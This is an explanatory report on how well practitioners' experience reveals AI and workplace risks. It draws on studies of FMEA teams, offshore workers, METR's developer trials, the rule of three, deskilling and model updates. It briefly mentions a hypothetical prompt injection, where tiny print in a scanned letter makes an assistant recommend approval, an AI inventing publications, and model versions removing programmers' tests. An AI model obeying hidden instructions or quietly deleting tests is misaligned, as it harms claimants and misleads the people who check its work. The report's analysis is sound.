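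The manager can judge whether an incident is relevant by asking what made the failure possible, whether the same conditions exist at the benefits office, and what would prevent it. Suppose another city's tool posted letters to old addresses because it took them from an outdated file. If the benefits office's assistant takes addresses from the current case record, the same failure is unlikely. The incident is still useful if it leads the engineer to check where the addresses come from.

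Tang and colleagues asked 21 students and researchers who were familiar with AI to draw a plan for assessing a product's risks, use the tool and then revise the plan. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all eleven measures, including completeness and confidence. But nobody else rated the plans, and there was no control group, so participants might also have rated their plans higher after spending the same time thinking about them without the tool. One participant said that the incident descriptions and sources made a rating feel "more defensible", but the rating may not have been more accurate.

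The evidence that the tool chooses relevant incidents also depends heavily on AI. GPT-4o supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking system, and then rated the tool's choice above that of a simpler text search in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). The researchers checked 50 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o's rating in 86%. The tool is therefore probably better than the simpler search at finding relevant incidents, but the study doesn't show that people who use it identify risks they would otherwise have missed.

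The participants noticed things the tool had left out, such as existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and differences in national law. The researchers added 13 headings based on these comments, and GPT-4o then preferred the tool's choices in 91% of comparisons. They had changed GPT-4o's judging criteria at the same time, so the new headings alone may not explain the increase.

Incident records can also anchor people's thinking. Public collections over-represent sudden failures, so a team that starts from them may think less about gradual harms, such as the stress at the call centre that automated its easy calls.

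### Machine-written scenarios

AI models can write about far more jobs than researchers have time to study. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, published in August 2026, researchers used GPT-4o mini to write 8,356 risk scenarios about AI agents, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The scenarios covered 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. The researchers then asked 45 workers in ten jobs to rate ten scenarios each about their own job, and the workers gave an average rating of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility.

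This is a better check than asking people who don't do the work, because a nurse or an accountant can recognise a scenario that misrepresents their job. However, people with the same job rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings cover only about 100 scenarios, or just over 1% of the collection.

A high plausibility rating doesn't show that a risk is real. Suppose the manager asks the caseworkers whether the assistant might confuse two claimants with the same surname. Most would probably call this plausible whether the assistant searched for files by surname or by claim number, so the manager would learn little from their answer about which it uses. The engineer's test with two claimants would be much better evidence, because its results would probably differ between the two cases.

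Language models are also good at writing plausible stories. Extra detail can make a scenario easier to imagine, but it also makes the scenario less likely, because every detail has to be true. The workers rated only scenarios that the model had written to be realistic. If the researchers had mixed in some that they knew to be impossible, they could have checked whether the workers rated those lower.

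People can also find a real risk implausible. In 1986, British scientists would presumably have given a low plausibility rating to the process that kept caesium in Cumbria's grass.

Mistaken actions by AI agents made up 30.6% of the scenarios in the collection, and the loss of workers' skills or oversight made up 21.3%. These shares are also easy to misread, because they describe only what the model wrote. It produced up to five scenarios for each task, so a task that millions of people do every day counted about as much as one that a few people do once a year. The shares also depend on the instructions, which required the model to consider technical faults, interactions with people and wider effects on society.

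The same would happen at the benefits office if the manager asked an AI model for five risks at each of the five steps from scanning to posting. A fifth of the risks would be about posting letters, even if the office had never posted one incorrectly.

The researchers warn that the share of scenarios in each category doesn't estimate how often that risk occurs in real workplaces. Yet they call fabrication by AI "rare" because it accounts for only 57 scenarios, or 0.7%. That share doesn't show that fabrication is rare at work, and Zhang and Lee's interviews include a workplace case in which ChatGPT invented a list of publications. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell into the category of geopolitical and security risks, so the researchers had to take that whole category from recorded incidents.

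When caseworkers respond to a risk from an AI-generated list, the recorder should ask whether they have seen it happen. Suppose the list suggests that the assistant may use another person's file. If caseworker B says that this sounds likely, the log should describe the risk as imagined and name the AI as its source. But if B remembers a draft from 9 October that quoted a stranger's income, the office has new practitioner evidence. The recorder should ask B to find the draft, and should also note that the list prompted the memory, because suggestions can distort what people remember.

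## How accurate are practitioners' judgements of frequency and severity?

Caseworker D told the benefits office about approving roughly 60 of 120 drafts without opening the original letters. That number may be right, or D may be remembering a few bad afternoons and the true number could be closer to 20. Workshops leave many risks off their lists, and for the risks they do list, people have to judge how often each one happens and how much harm it does, usually from memory. Researchers have tested such judgements in offshore oil, construction, hospitals and software development.

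### What a fair test needs

To check D's estimate, the office needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The case-file system could provide one by recording each time someone opens an original letter. The measure also has to define the event as D did. If D glanced at a first page for two seconds and didn't count that as opening the letter, the system's count would differ from D's without either being wrong. The office must also know the exposure, which is 120 drafts between 5 and 23 October. A log from November wouldn't test the estimate, because D may have changed the habit after admitting to it.

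Comparing two groups' opinions doesn't show which group is more accurate. Cooper (1997), in *Evidence from Safety Culture that Risk Perception is Culturally Determined*, collected ratings of 71 unsafe acts and conditions from 194 people in British construction. Site workers rated the risks higher than managers did. For housekeeping, for example, the workers' average risk score was 88 and the managers' was 55. Cooper describes the managers as underestimating the risks relative to the workers, but leaves open which group was more accurate. The workers were closer to the hazards, but the managers may have seen more accident figures.

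Researchers usually use injury or death rates as an independent measure of risk, as Bohm and Harris (2010) explain in *Risk Perception and Risk-Taking Behavior of Construction Site Dumper Drivers*. For disasters too rare to count, they use engineers' calculations of the risk.

### Offshore workers and the risk of disaster

*Risk Perceptions of Offshore Workers on UK Oil and Gas Platforms* (Fleming, Flin and colleagues, 1998) used a 15-section questionnaire to study how accurately 622 employees on six British installations perceived their risks. The project's main report, *Risk perception and safety in the offshore oil and gas industry* (Flin, 1996), compared the workers' perceptions with risk calculations for each platform and examined how those perceptions related to past accidents.

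*Risk perception and safety in the UK offshore oil and gas industry*, a conference paper from the same project, reports that workers' relative feelings of safety about major hazards, such as explosions and blow-outs, agreed with the calculated risks. Attwood, summarising the answers in a thesis on offshore accidents, reports that about 80% of workers felt basically safe. Among threats to the whole platform, a collision with a ship made the most workers feel unsafe (11%), followed by sabotage and a helicopter crash (8% each), an explosion or toxic gas leak (7% each), and a blow-out or fire (6% each).

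This agreement is only about how the risks rank. A worker who feels less safe about ship collisions than about blow-outs may have ranked the two correctly without knowing whether a collision is likely once in a hundred years or once in ten thousand. Nobody can convert "11% felt unsafe" into a probability and check whether it is accurate.

It is also unclear how much the workers had learned from experience, since few people go through a blow-out. The questionnaire covered the platform's safety case, the document in which an operator explains how it controls major hazards. If workers had learned the order of the hazards from briefings about that document, the agreement would show that they had listened, and they might do much worse on hazards nobody had analysed for them.

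Everyday accidents are harder to compare. Slipping was the individual hazard that made the most workers feel unsafe (14%), ahead of bad weather (13%) and falling objects (11%). Attwood also reports that on British drilling rigs from April 1997 to September 1998, manual handling, such as lifting and carrying, accounted for the most accidents (53), while trips and slips accounted for fewer than 30. The survey covered different installations in different years, so these counts don't prove that the workers ranked the hazards wrongly. Manual handling also isn't among the ten individual hazards in Attwood's summary of the survey, and if the questionnaire left it out, workers couldn't say whether it worried them.

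In the project's statistical model, organisational factors such as managers' commitment to safety had the greatest direct effect on the workers' perception of risk. A worker's rating of the explosion risk may therefore partly reflect their opinion of the managers. That opinion could be useful evidence, because managers who neglect maintenance make explosions more likely. But it could also come from a general mood that affects every answer, and a single survey can't easily separate the two.

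Studies of other jobs have found larger errors. *Risk Perception* (2011), in the UN labour agency's ILO Encyclopaedia, reports that railway shunters, miners, and forestry and construction workers greatly underestimated the risks of their most common tasks, compared with accident statistics. They tended to overestimate the risks of obviously dangerous things their colleagues did. Checking drafts is a caseworker's most common task, so caseworkers may underestimate its risks too, although nobody has tested this.

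### Dumper drivers on building sites

Bohm and Harris showed 40 British drivers of dumpers, the small open vehicles that carry earth around building sites, photographs of seven situations, two at a time, and asked which was riskier. They left out four drivers who contradicted themselves too often, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Five experts from fields such as dumper manufacturing, training and regulation did the same exercise. The researchers then compared the drivers' and experts' rankings with one they had calculated from 136 accidents between 2000 and 2005. In the table, 7 is the highest risk.

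| Situation | Share of accidents | Rank from accidents | Drivers' rank | Experts' rank | Drivers who said they did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with the skip still raised | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Jumping off the footplate | 0.7% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Sitting in the seat while an excavator loads the dumper | 4.5% | 3 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Driving downhill in a high gear with a full load | 8.5% | 4 | 4 | 6= | 0 |
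| Crossing rough ground at top speed | 14.0% | 5= | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Driving with the load blocking the view | 14.0% | 5= | 5 | 6= | 5 |
| Turning uphill with a full load | 14.7% | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The drivers' biggest error was ranking sitting under the excavator as most dangerous. They reasoned that someone hit by an excavator bucket would probably die, and Bohm and Harris conclude that drivers judged risks more by how dreadful an accident would be than by how often it happened. The experts made different errors. They ranked driving fast over rough ground third from the bottom, though it caused 14% of accidents. Bohm and Harris suggest that this is because Britain publishes no statistics on dumper accidents, so even experts could not correct their estimates.

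The drivers' ranking had a correlation of 0.58 with the accident ranking, and the experts' had 0.66, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but with only seven items, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant. Both groups may still have had a fair idea of the order.

The accident figures also don't account for how often drivers do each thing. Driving downhill in a high gear caused 8.5% of accidents, yet none of the drivers said they did it. If drivers rarely do this, it may be extremely dangerous each time, and the experts who ranked it joint highest could have been right in that sense. The researchers asked only which situation was riskier, so participants could have judged the risk on one occasion or the total accidents in a year. A disagreement between rankings and accident figures is evidence of error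 only if both refer to the same kind of risk.

### Two hospital teams and 22 incidents

The most relevant test for a risk workshop comes from *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), which checked the results of two FMEA teams with 14 members in total. The teams worked at separate large teaching hospitals in the same English trust. In 2009, each team analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

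Shebl first followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories and watched nurses prepare the drugs. The teams' maps contained the same main steps she had seen, in more detail, so the teams described their own work well.

The researchers then sent the results to 56 other health workers, but only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had missed important failures, including failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's age and weight, and thought some risks deserved much higher scores. Three replies show little about how common such objections would be.

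For comparison, the researchers searched the trust's incident database from January 2006 to January 2009. They found 52 incidents involving the two drugs and were left with 22 after excluding those outside the scope of the exercise, such as incidents with children or dialysis patients.

Of these, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were drugs prescribed by the wrong route. Staff had reported omitted doses more often than any other failure, yet neither team had listed them. Perhaps a mistake with a dose comes to mind more easily than an omitted one.

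The teams' probability scores also had little relationship to the number of reports. Each team had scored probability from 1 to 10, where 5 meant once every six months and 9 meant once every three or four days. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The one failure that a team scored at 9 appeared in the database as "rare".

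The teams' severity scores were also higher than the database ratings. Every matching incident had caused no harm or minor harm, but the teams scored most of the failures between 5 and 7, and three of them 8, which meant major injury. The correlations between the teams' scores and the database ratings were 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability, and the researchers report that neither was significant. The 0.77 correlation is fairly high, so the teams may have had some sense of which failures were more likely, even if their estimates were far above the reporters'.

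### What the incident reports leave out

Incident reports are incomplete, so these differences don't show that the teams were wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system recorded about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found by reading patients' records. In another, voluntary reports captured 1% of prescribing errors. Nurses have estimated that staff report between 25% and 63% of medication errors.

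Suppose a failure appears in the database once in three years, and a team estimated that it happens "at least once a month". The database can't show whether the team was right, because it doesn't show what share of such failures staff report. If they report 1%, the failure happened about 100 times, or nearly three times a month, and the team was right. If they report 63%, it happened once or twice in the three years, and the team's estimate was far too high.

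Part of the comparison wasn't independent either, because the health workers who reported the incidents had also supplied the database's ratings of severity and likely recurrence. The researchers were therefore partly comparing one group of practitioners' judgements with another's. The groups were also rating different things. The reporters had usually seen what happened to the patient, whereas an FMEA team has to imagine what could happen. Shebl and colleagues think the teams may have assumed the worst. A wrong dose that didn't harm one patient could still injure another, so a high score for possible harm and a low one for actual harm can both be correct.

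The seven reports are enough to show that patients missed doses, even if many other incidents went unreported. They don't show that omitted doses were the most common failure, because a blank space on a drug chart may be easier to notice than a badly calculated dose. The evidence that the teams overlooked a real problem is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they overestimated how often things went wrong.

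A researcher could have tested the frequencies better by reading a random sample of patients' charts and counting each type of failure. Shebl and colleagues recommend that future studies collect such objective data, but warn that collecting it for every listed failure would be impractical and expensive. Much of FMEA's appeal is that a team can finish it without such data.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

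Even if each score were reasonable, FMEA combines them badly. A team multiplies its scores for severity, probability and detectability, each from 1 to 10, to get a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × probability × detectability

A higher detectability score means that a failure is harder to catch. The team then deals with the highest totals first.

These scores are only ordinal. They rank failures but don't measure how far apart the ranks are, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The steps can be very uneven. On the hospitals' probability scale, going from 8 (about once a month) to 9 (once every three or four days) means a failure is eight or nine times as frequent, but raises the risk priority number by only an eighth.

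This can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the benefits office uses the hospitals' scale. It gives skipped pages a severity of 4, a probability of 9 and a detectability of 5, for a total of 180. A wrong appeal deadline gets 5, 8 and 5, for a total of 200, so the office fixes the deadlines first. But skipped pages happen eight or nine times as often as wrong deadlines. The order is right only if a wrong deadline does at least eight or nine times as much harm, and rating its severity 5 instead of 4 doesn't imply that.

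Shebl and colleagues describe further problems, drawing on earlier work by an engineer, Bowles:

- The totals run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of these numbers can occur, so 88% of the range is empty. The highest possible total is 1,000 and the next is 900, followed by 810 and 800. A gap of 100 between two risks may therefore reflect one point on one scale.
- Very different risks can get the same total. There are 24 ways to reach 60. One is a failure with the worst possible severity (10 × 6 × 1), and another is a fairly mild one (3 × 4 × 5).
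- The effect of a small disagreement depends on the other scores. A failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 has a total of 192. Raising the severity by one point brings it to 256. A failure with scores of 8, 3 and 8 also has a total of 192, but one more point of severity brings it only to 216.

The last problem matters because practitioners can easily disagree by one point. If one nurse persuades the team to score a failure 4 instead of 3, that failure could move ahead of dozens of others in the ranking.

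HFMEA uses four-point scales and doesn't multiply by detectability, but Shebl and colleagues expect it to share at least some of these problems. The accident ranking that Bohm and Harris used to judge the dumper drivers also shares some of them. They multiplied each situation's share of accidents by a severity weight, with 3 for a major injury and 5 for a death. Sitting under the excavator scored 4.5 × 5 = 22.5, the fifth highest of the seven. If the weight for a death had been 10, this situation would have scored 45 and come second. The drivers' biggest error would then have been much smaller, even though the accidents were the same.

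Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams can discuss what might go wrong without assigning numbers. If the benefits office wants numbers, it can keep frequency and severity separate and use real units. The manager learns more from "three skipped pages in 40 comparisons under version 2.3" and "a family may wait a week for its money" than from a score of 180, and the engineer can check the first.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

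The tests so far have relied on imperfect records. A randomised trial can produce a much better measure, and one tested what people believed about AI's effect on their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

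The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether to allow any AI tools or ban generative AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI. Most recorded their screens, which let the researchers check that they followed the rules.

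Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time on the tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 143 minutes with AI allowed, but the developers would believe it had taken about 96.

The slowdown was calculated from task times that the developers reported themselves. They still drew the wrong conclusion, probably because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Months of experience changed their average estimate by only four percentage points.

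Outside experts were less accurate than the practitioners. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. All three groups thought AI would save time, but it made the work take longer.

The trial tested a benefit rather than a harm, and only among experienced people on large projects they knew well. Still, it showed that competent practitioners with recent experience misjudged how a tool affected their own work. A caseworker who says that the assistant saves an hour a day, or that checking its drafts catches most of its mistakes, is making the same kind of comparison with something that didn't happen.

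### METR's second experiment

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first. In February 2026, METR (2026) published these results, where a minus sign means that AI saved time and the range shows the uncertainty:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Range |
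|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates point to a speedup, but both ranges include no effect. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true benefit is probably larger than these estimates. It calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

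The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. AI would have saved the most time on these tasks, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Some developers ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

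METR learned much of this by asking the developers. It measured a small speedup among the new recruits, and the participants explained why that figure was probably too low. Practitioners had been unreliable about the size of an effect, but they were a good source on what was going wrong with the experiment. METR still treats developers' estimates of very large speedups with caution because of what happened in the first trial.

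### Which claims the tests support

The caseworker who complained about skipped pages claimed that the failure can happen, and also made claims about how it happens, how often, and how much it matters. The hospital study most strongly supports the first kind of claim, that a failure can happen. Its teams listed types of failure that did appear in the records, and they described the steps of their work accurately. But they didn't mention omitted doses, which shows why a manager shouldn't assume that a risk missing from practitioners' lists is safe to ignore.

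None of these studies directly tested practitioners' explanations of how a failure happens. The closest was the study by Becker and colleagues, in which developers wrongly believed that AI had made them work faster. That mistake is a good reason to distrust claims about a tool's overall effect, but a weaker reason to doubt simpler explanations. For example, if a caseworker says that the assistant skips pages when the scan is crooked, an engineer can test this in a few minutes.

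These studies give little support to practitioners' claims about frequency. Offshore workers ranked major hazards in roughly the right order, perhaps with help from their employers' analyses, but none of the studies shows that practitioners can give accurate rates from memory. On severity, practitioners can describe the harm a failure might do, but the hospital scores show how easily people confuse a possible injury with a typical one.

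Unlike most of the estimates in the studies, D's is a count of D's own recent actions out of a known total. That should make it easier to get right than a score from 1 to 10, but D is still relying on memory. The office can have the system log each original letter that D opens over the next two weeks, ask D to estimate how many they opened before seeing the log, and compare the two.

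## Which AI risks can experience not reveal?

Caseworker D at least took part in every approval that the office wanted to count. For other risks, the caseworkers may have nothing to remember, because the failure is rare or slow, or harms someone they never meet. Asking them more carefully won't reveal these risks.

### When experience leads to good judgement

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the same signs tend to come before the same events, and people must get enough practice to learn those signs, with quick and clear feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career studying intuitions that go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions are often right. Some nurses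 in intensive care units for newborns could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, because such events are too complex to forecast. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise develops only under particular conditions.

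Caseworker A meets both conditions when checking incomes. A compares the figure in each draft with the claimant's payslip and finds out within a minute whether the assistant copied it correctly. After a few hundred drafts, A may sense that a figure is wrong before opening the payslip, and the office should take that feeling seriously.

If caseworker F approves a wrong refusal, F finds out only when a tribunal overturns it, perhaps a year later, after F has checked another 2,000 drafts. Suppose F approves 100 wrong refusals, ten of those claimants appeal and eight win. F cannot tell the other 92 refusals from correct ones. F may learn little even from the eight that were overturned, because a tribunal can overturn a decision on evidence that F never had. Kahneman and Klein describe such feedback as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and think it encourages overconfidence.

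Feedback can also be quick but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. A caseworker could make a similar mistake by asking for extra documents whenever a claim feels dishonest. Some honest claimants would give up, and their withdrawn claims would look like prevented fraud.

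F may feel as sure as A. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for the developers in METR's first trial. It is safer to ask how someone learned to make a particular judgement. People can be expert in one part of a job and not in another, so A's skill with payslips doesn't make A a good judge of refusals.

### Twelve thousand letters without a breach

By early March 2027, each of the twelve caseworkers has handled 1,000 letters. None of them has seen a privacy breach, meaning a letter containing another person's details. A national service that sends 100,000 letters a month is thinking of buying the same assistant and asks the manager whether it is safe.

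Suppose every letter has the same chance, *p*, of containing a breach. The chance that one letter is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* letters are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the breach rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that fits the office's experience reasonably well, the manager can look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

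(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, 12,000 letters with no breaches give an upper bound on the breach rate of 1 in 4,000, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, the office would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no breaches. At that upper bound, the national service would have 25 breaches a month. The true number could also be zero, and the caseworkers' experience can't distinguish between the two.

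Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons who were reporting no serious complications from keyhole operations. In the published series they chose, no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel, but the upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

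The bound of 1 in 4,000 also depends on the caseworkers noticing every breach. A draft that contains a stranger's income looks normal to anyone who doesn't open the original, and D skipped that step about half the time. If staff notice only one breach in five, 12,000 letters provide as much evidence as 2,400 fully checked ones. The upper bound is then 1 in 800, or 125 breaches a month nationally.

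A rarer failure would probably never have appeared at all. If the assistant causes a breach once in 100,000 letters, the chance of at least one in 12,000 is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹²'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 11%

If staff notice one in five breaches, the chance that they know about a breach is just over 2%. The national service could expect a breach every month.

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule assumes that each trial has only two possible outcomes, that the trials are independent, and that the probability stays constant. Breaches might not be independent. If they happened only when an overnight file transfer went wrong, one bad night could spoil every letter the next day. The office would then have had about 125 chances to see the problem, one for each working day, instead of 12,000. The upper bound would be about one bad day in 42.

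Applying the result to the national service also assumes that its letters resemble the office's. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They tested three small language models on simple maths problems, changing the names and numbers many thousands of times. The failures clustered on a few inputs. In three examples, a single value, such as a particular fraction, appeared in 81% to 86% of a model's failures.

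Suppose the assistant confuses two claimants only when they share a surname and a building, and then only one time in ten. If 1 letter in 10,000 at the office involves such a pair, a breach occurs once in 100,000 letters and the caseworkers will probably see none. If the national service covers cities where 1 letter in 200 involves such a pair, it will have about 50 breaches a month, twice the supposed ceiling.

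AI companies have the same difficulty even with far more data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They had new models answer messages from earlier conversations to see how each model would behave after release. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to address this by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolating from the highest estimates. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A caseworker can't estimate these probabilities from memory, because the assistant normally writes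 only one draft for each letter.

### Slow loss of skill

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied cancer specialists and their colleagues during the first year in which a hospital system used an AI tool to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster, the plans improved on a standard measure, and staff reported more confidence. But after a few months, some began to worry. One experienced specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

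The clinicians had noticed something that the hospital's performance figures didn't show. But the researchers relied on interviews, workshops and sessions in which people thought aloud while working. These methods are much better for finding out whether people feel less skilled than for measuring how much skill they have lost.

Measuring whether using AI erodes people's skills requires them to work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI.

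An individual doctor could hardly have noticed this drop in adenoma detection. Doctors don't see the growths they miss, and the difference in how many they found could easily be luck. The study included an average of about 42 procedures per doctor before the change and 34 after it, and the average doctor found adenomas in about twelve patients before and about eight after.

The fall may not have been caused by a loss of skill, either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections, including that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two related measures didn't fall significantly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool, and found no loss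 of skill. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. A fall to roughly 23% is within the statistical uncertainty, so a moderate loss remains possible.

Results for individual doctors varied much more. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. If these two had judged AI's effect from their own results, they would have reached opposite conclusions. The benefits office would also need to combine results from all its caseworkers. For example, each caseworker could write a few letters without the assistant every three months for a supervisor to grade.

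### People and patterns out of sight

Some harms happen quickly, but practitioners don't see them because they affect strangers. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, one participant "didn't notice" that AI had changed the criteria for evaluating candidates. If such a change led the recruiter to reject a good applicant, the recruiter would have little chance to discover the mistake, because they would interview other people instead. Similarly, caseworkers don't hear about a wrong refusal when the claimant accepts it. Their office could find more of these errors by reviewing a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

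Other harms appear only when someone puts many cases together, as researchers did with the care summaries that played down women's needs. In hiring, for example, suppose five employers use AI to screen the same applicants, and each rejects one good applicant in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only about one good applicant in 3,000. If they all make the same mistakes, all five will reject one in five, even though each recruiter sees the same error rate in both cases.

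Real systems probably fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

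Misuse is hard to learn about because the people responsible try to hide it. A caseworker may handle many forged payslips and learn to recognise only the clumsy ones. Kahneman and Klein mention that auditors who are good at checking figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

The past frequency of misuse is also a poor guide to future misuse. Suppose someone discovers that a line of tiny print in a scanned letter can make the assistant recommend approval. That person may use the trick again and tell others, so the chance of an attack could rise sharply within a week. The rule of three doesn't apply here because it assumes a constant probability. Even if none of 12,000 letters had contained the trick, the national service couldn't rule out its use later.

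### What an update makes out of date

Suppose the vendor replaces version 2.4 of the assistant after 20 weeks. Only the last 2,400 of the office's 12,000 letters come from the new version, so the upper bound on its breach rate is 1 in 800, even if staff notice every breach. If they notice one in five, the upper bound is 1 in 160, or up to 625 breaches a month in the national service. The manager can include the older letters only by assuming that the update didn't make breaches more likely.

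An update can also make experienced users worse at catching mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who has learned over a year to trust an AI system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is more accurate overall (98%, up from 95%) but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes and continues to trust the system.

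Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which players judged whether boxes were defective. An AI system advised them, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Players gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also work out the answer without the AI, for no gain or loss. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. Players whose improved AI made new kinds of mistakes did worse than players whose AI stayed the same, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

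Real updates introduce new mistakes too. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models judge how relevant a text was to a search query. One update to Google's Gemini Flash Lite improved overall agreement with human judges, but the new version misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the old one had judged correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested small open models and found that such new mistakes, which they call negative flips, didn't simply occur on the questions that were hardest for the old model. One old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor named the howler monkey. A caseworker therefore can't predict an update's new mistakes just by remembering which letters the old version had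 trouble with.

An AI model's behavior can stay the same for several versions and then change. According to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus left out the tests that programmers had placed in a file of Rust code, and the next version kept all 28. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the Python tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. A programmer who had learned from one version whether to check for missing tests could have been wrong about the next.

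Users may not even know that an update has happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one the company had evaluated. A company can also change a model's instructions or safety filters without changing the model's name. The "2.4" in the benefits office's log is the vendor's version number, which could stay the same while the underlying model changes.

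Model updates make slow feedback even less useful. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), companies retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. By the time a tribunal overturns one of F's refusals, the model that drafted the letter may no longer be available. F would then be unable to use the lesson to judge that model's drafts or ask the engineer to reproduce the mistake.

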